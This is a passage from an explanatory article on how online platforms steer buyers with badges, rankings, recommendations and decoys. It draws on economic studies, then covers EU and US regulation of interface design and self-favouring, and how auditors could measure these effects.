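Now suppose most visitors buy nothing, an option with a weight of 90 that earns the platform nothing. The average profit per visitor is then only 0.19, so a badge on any of the three pairs would raise it, though c is still the best choice. If the platform instead earned the same margin on every pair, it would put the badge on a, the most popular. That would raise the share of visitors who buy something from 10% to 14.3%, compared with 11.8% for a badge on c.

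### When buyers and sellers respond

Buyers can also limit a platform's framing by leaving. Suppose a customer who buys headphone accessories every month has a 90% chance of coming back after each purchase. Without badges, that customer makes ten purchases on average, for a total profit of 19. Marking c raises the profit per purchase to 2.25, but if it also lowers the chance of coming back by two percentage points, to 88%, the total falls to 18.75.

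This works only if customers notice that something is wrong. They may notice that product c is disappointing, but they are less likely to find out that they would have preferred product a. Some will have no reason to complain, because the badge showed them a product they had overlooked and like better.

A misleading badge can do less harm on the least popular item than on a more popular one. In the example where buyers must choose an item, a badge on c, the least popular, makes 13 of every 100 buyers switch, compared with 17 for a badge on a. If the added appeal disappears after the purchase, buyers lose slightly less on average when the badge is on c.

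Sellers also respond to rankings. Eisfeld (2023), in *How Do Online Product Rankings Influence Sellers' Pricing Behavior?*, used Expedia listings from two months in early 2019 and estimated that raising the price by one dollar moved a hotel about three places down the list. This gives hotels an extra reason to keep prices low. In Eisfeld's simulations, they charged €1.89 less on average than they would under a random order, which left consumers better off and hotels worse off. At Expedia's standard commission of 15%, the lower price would cost the platform about 28 cents per night booked, which it could easily recover through extra bookings.

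The simulations use search costs that Ursu estimated from the older Expedia experiment, so they assume that people's willingness to search had not changed. Rankings can also discourage low prices. Eisfeld cites research by Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, who found that hotels got worse positions on travel sites when they charged less on their own websites. Travel sites earn no commission when customers book directly with the hotel.

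### Hotel rankings for revenue and for consumers

Travel sites take a percentage of the price, so they earn more from bookings at expensive hotels. At a 15% commission, a $300 room brings in $45 and a $100 room brings in $15. If every hotel gained equally from a higher position, the most profitable order would put the most expensive hotels first. But the Expedia data showed that cheap and attractive hotels gain more. In the profit rule, these hotels have lower margins but a larger v.

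*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) estimated how these two forces balance. In the model, people see the first few hotels, then decide whether to scroll down for more or click on one they have seen. The best order for consumers puts the hotels with the highest expected utility first. To rank for revenue, Greminger filled the list from the bottom. The method tries each hotel in last place, keeps the one that leaves total revenue highest, then moves up a place and repeats.

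An earlier version of the paper gives these results, as changes from a random order:

| Ranking | Platform revenue | Bookings | Average price paid | Consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +3.8% | +4.0% | −0.2% | +0.35% |
| Best for consumers | +9.7% | +13.8% | −3.6% | +0.98% |
| Built for revenue | +14.9% | +8.6% | +5.9% | +0.92% |
| Most expensive first | +3.7% | −5.0% | +9.2% | −0.78% |

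The ranking designed for revenue benefited consumers nearly as much as the one designed for consumers. Both produced higher revenue and welfare than Expedia's own ranking. The March 2026 version also concludes that the trade-offs are limited, and adds that this holds whether or not consumers realise the ranking has changed.

The welfare figures are all small, however. Even the worst possible order for consumers reduced welfare by only 1.25%, so two rankings could differ only slightly on this measure. The choice of ranking affected the platform more than consumers, since switching from the consumer ranking to the revenue ranking raised platform revenue by almost 5%.

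The conclusion also depends on the model. Compiani and colleagues used the same Expedia data and found substantial trade-offs between revenue and consumer welfare. In their model, consumers know about every hotel from the start, and a low position only makes a hotel harder to inspect. Greminger argues that scrolling explains the effect of position on bookings better, which seems reasonable for a list of 30 hotels. But neither study observed how far people scrolled.

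Greminger counts only revenue from commissions or markups that are a fixed share of the price. A platform has another reason to promote a hotel if it sells sponsored places or if its commission varies between hotels. Eisfeld reports industry estimates of commissions between 10% and 25%. At those rates, a $160 room could earn the platform between $16 and $40, so it might prefer a hotel that pays a higher commission even if guests liked that hotel less.

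### Recommending a product to people it does not suit

A platform with personal data can also choose who gets a recommendation. *Inflated Recommendations*, by the economists Martin Peitz and Anton Sobolev, explains why a firm might deliberately recommend a product to some people who will regret buying it.

Suppose a product costs 75 to supply and a firm has 100 potential customers. Seventy are flexible, and the product is worth 90 to each of them. The other 30 are picky. The product is worth 110 to each of the 15 it suits and 30 to each of the 15 it does not, and only the firm can tell them apart.

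The firm charges 90 and recommends the product to all 15 picky customers it suits and to 5 it doesn't suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation has a 75% chance of a good match, so the product is worth 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90 on average, just enough for the customer to buy it. The firm makes 90 sales and a profit of 1,350. With honest recommendations at the same price, it would make 85 sales and a profit of 1,275. The five extra customers each pay 90 for something worth 30 to them, which is less than it cost to supply.

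A ban on such recommendations would help here. The firm would then do best to recommend honestly and keep the price at 90, and the total gain to the firm and its customers would rise from 1,350 to 1,575.

But with 54 picky customers and 46 flexible ones, the same ban would backfire. Without it, the firm would again charge 90 and inflate its recommendations, for a profit of 1,230. With it, honest recommendations at 90 would earn only 1,095. The firm could instead charge 110 to the picky customers the product suits and send flexible customers to a less convenient website without recommendations. If the inconvenience reduces what flexible customers would pay by 10, to 80, the firm would earn 1,175. Customers gain nothing on average in either case, so the ban reduces the total gain to the firm and its customers from 1,230 to 1,175.

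Peitz and Sobolev find that regulation can also help or backfire when an intermediary makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the price. A regulator could always achieve the best outcome by making the permitted recommendations depend on the price, but it would need to know a lot about costs and tastes to write such a rule.

### Decoys in recommendation lists

A platform can also steer buyers by adding a decoy, an option that few people want but that makes another option look better by comparison. For example, a shop that wants to sell b might add a pair of headphones that costs the same as b but sounds worse. A decoy changes the set of available options, S, but not the framed set, F, so its effect is not a framing effect.

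*The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports a randomised laboratory experiment on decoys in recommendation lists. The decoy increased demand for the target when recommendations were not personalised, as in earlier research, but reduced demand when they were personalised. The paper's explanation is that people expect personal recommendations to be good, so a poor one makes them doubt the whole system. A platform that uses decoys to steer people could therefore lose sales of the product it wants to promote.

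The distinction between decoys and frames is less clear if the decoy was already on sale and the platform starts recommending it, which adds it to the framed set. If a shopper then switches from a to b, the frame-dependent utility model cannot explain the choice, because recommending one option has led the shopper to choose a different one.

### European rules on interfaces and rankings

The EU regulates framing through several overlapping laws. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on how the ban applies to specific practices, such as giving some choices more prominence when asking users to decide. The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers,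 so consumer law will often govern a shop's misleading badge instead.

In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for its blue "verified" checkmark without the company meaningfully checking who they were. The checkmark had once given users information about an account, and many could reasonably have thought it still did.

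Other rules require disclosure. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. The largest platforms must also offer a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. A 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses requires platforms to tell sellers what determines their ranking, including any effect of payments. EU consumer law requires marketplaces to give shoppers the main ranking criteria and bans search results that hide paid placement.

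The Digital Markets Act goes further for the few very large companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) bans them from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. On 23 July 2026, the Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and lodging (European Commission, 2026, *Case DMA.100193*). The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach that began in March 2024. A penalty for restrictions on app developers in the Play Store brought the total to €890 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google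 fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*.

The search fine is about €16 million for each of the 28 months of the breach. A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the ranking, and outsiders know far less than the company about that gain. Cease-and-desist orders matter more if the favourable ranking earned more than €16 million a month.

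In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The Commission reported that moving the top search result to third place cut its clicks by about half, so relevance alone could not explain why top results get more clicks. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its explanatory memorandum argues that existing rules predate personalisation, influencer marketing and subscription-based digital services. The proposal would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

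Article 10 of the draft Digital Fairness Act would ban any trader from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This would close a gap in the Digital Services Act, which covers only platforms. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. Examples include fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

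Influencers would have to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect many member states. These rules could still change, because the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. They would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

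In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to update the list of banned designs but think it should cover offline practices too. They point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that unfair practices can affect. A video site that keeps people watching could therefore fall under the law even if nobody buys anything. They leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers who use AI agents. A badge that only an agent sees could change what its user buys without deceiving the user directly.

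None of these laws clearly settles whether a shop may put a badge on c, the least popular headphones with the highest margin. Labelling them "Best quality" would probably break consumer law, while the legality of "Recommended" depends on what shoppers take the word to mean. The ban on self-favouring would apply only if the shop belonged to a gatekeeper and c were the gatekeeper's own product. A gatekeeper could still promote another seller's product in return for a higher commission, as long as it met its other obligations.

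### Action in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied mainly on general laws against deceptive practices. In its largest case on interface design, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime.

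This case was about signing up and cancelling, not about which products Amazon marks. In a separate antitrust suit in 2023, the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of biasing search results towards its own products over others that it knew were better. The profit rule predicts this kind of bias when a platform earns more from its own products, but that doesn't prove Amazon's results were biased.

### Whether disclosure weakens a frame

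Disclosure should work best when a badge changes what people believe. In the earlier example of a shop with 100 pairs of headphones, a badge meant a 75% chance that a pair was excellent. If the shop starts giving badges to the pairs with the highest margins, and margins are unrelated to quality, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for any other pair. Shoppers who don't know about the change will still believe it is 75%. A clear notice beside the badge would correct them, while an explanation in the terms and conditions would reach only those who read it.

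Disclosure reduces a frame's effect less when the frame works by drawing attention or saving effort. In the list experiment by Fong and colleagues, a little over half of the position effect came from effort or habits of attention, so even perfect disclosure would have left much of it in place. Telling AI shopping agents to ignore position also made little difference, and "Sponsored" tags made them only slightly less likely to pick a product.

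*Inflated Recommendations* suggests that telling people how a recommendation system works on average does not fully protect them, because they still do not know whether their own recommendation is a bad one. Picky customers in the model already know how often the firm recommends the product to people it does not suit, and they adjust their expectations correctly. The firm still inflates its recommendations, and some customers still regret buying.

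The profit rule gives the same result. If disclosure halves the effect of every badge, a badge on c adds 1 to its weight instead of 2, and the platform's average profit with c marked falls from 2.25 to 2.09. That is still more than 1.9, and marking c remains the most profitable choice. Weaker badges reduce the platform's gain but do not change which margins are above average, so disclosure changes the decision only if it eliminates the effect, turns it negative or drives customers away.

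Greminger found that revenue-based hotel rankings benefited consumers even when they didn't know what the rankings were for. If that holds elsewhere, secrecy about a ranking's purpose is not in itself evidence of harm.

### What an auditor could measure

Sales records alone can't show how a badge affects what people buy, so an auditor would need to randomise the badge. An outsider could do this without the platform's cooperation by using a browser extension, as Lill and colleagues did.

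The main obstacle is sample size. On the freelance marketplace, the badge raised orders for endorsed services from about 5 to about 7 per 1,000 users. If each user placed at most one such order, an auditor would need about 23,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Getting that many people to install an extension would be difficult, but a large platform could run the test on its own site in a few days. A regulator might therefore do better to require the platform to run the experiment and hand over the data.

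To test for self-favouring, the auditor could randomly swap the positions of a platform's own service and a rival's. If most clicks go to whichever service is in the better position, the platform's service gets much of its traffic from its placement. If users mostly click the same service in either position, they prefer that service. The test measures how many clicks the better position adds, but the ban in the Digital Markets Act concerns how a gatekeeper treats its rivals, whether or not that treatment changes what users click.

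An auditor would need confidential data on commissions to test whether a platform gives badges to products with higher margins in order to raise its profit. If it does, those products should get badges more often than lower-margin products with similar prices, ratings and past sales. The auditor would also have to check that the high-margin products were not better in some way that the ratings miss, such as faster delivery.

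Randomisation can also show whether disclosure works. The auditor would randomly assign visitors to four groups, with or without the badge and with or without a notice explaining how the shop awards it. If the badge raised c's share by 13 points without the notice and 5 points with it, the notice would have removed about 60% of the badge's effect. The test should run long enough for regular customers to learn what the badge means.

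It is harder to show that a badge distorts choices in a way that harms people, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act might require. Data on returns could help show this. Suppose a badge on c raises its share from 20% to 33.3%, and returns across all three pairs rise from 5% to 6% of purchases. If the badge affects returns only through the people who switch, who make 13.3% of purchases, their return rate is 7.5 points higher than it would have been without the badge (1 point divided by 13.3%). That would be evidence of harm, but a flat return rate would not prove the badge harmless, because people often keep products they like less than the ones they would otherwise have bought.
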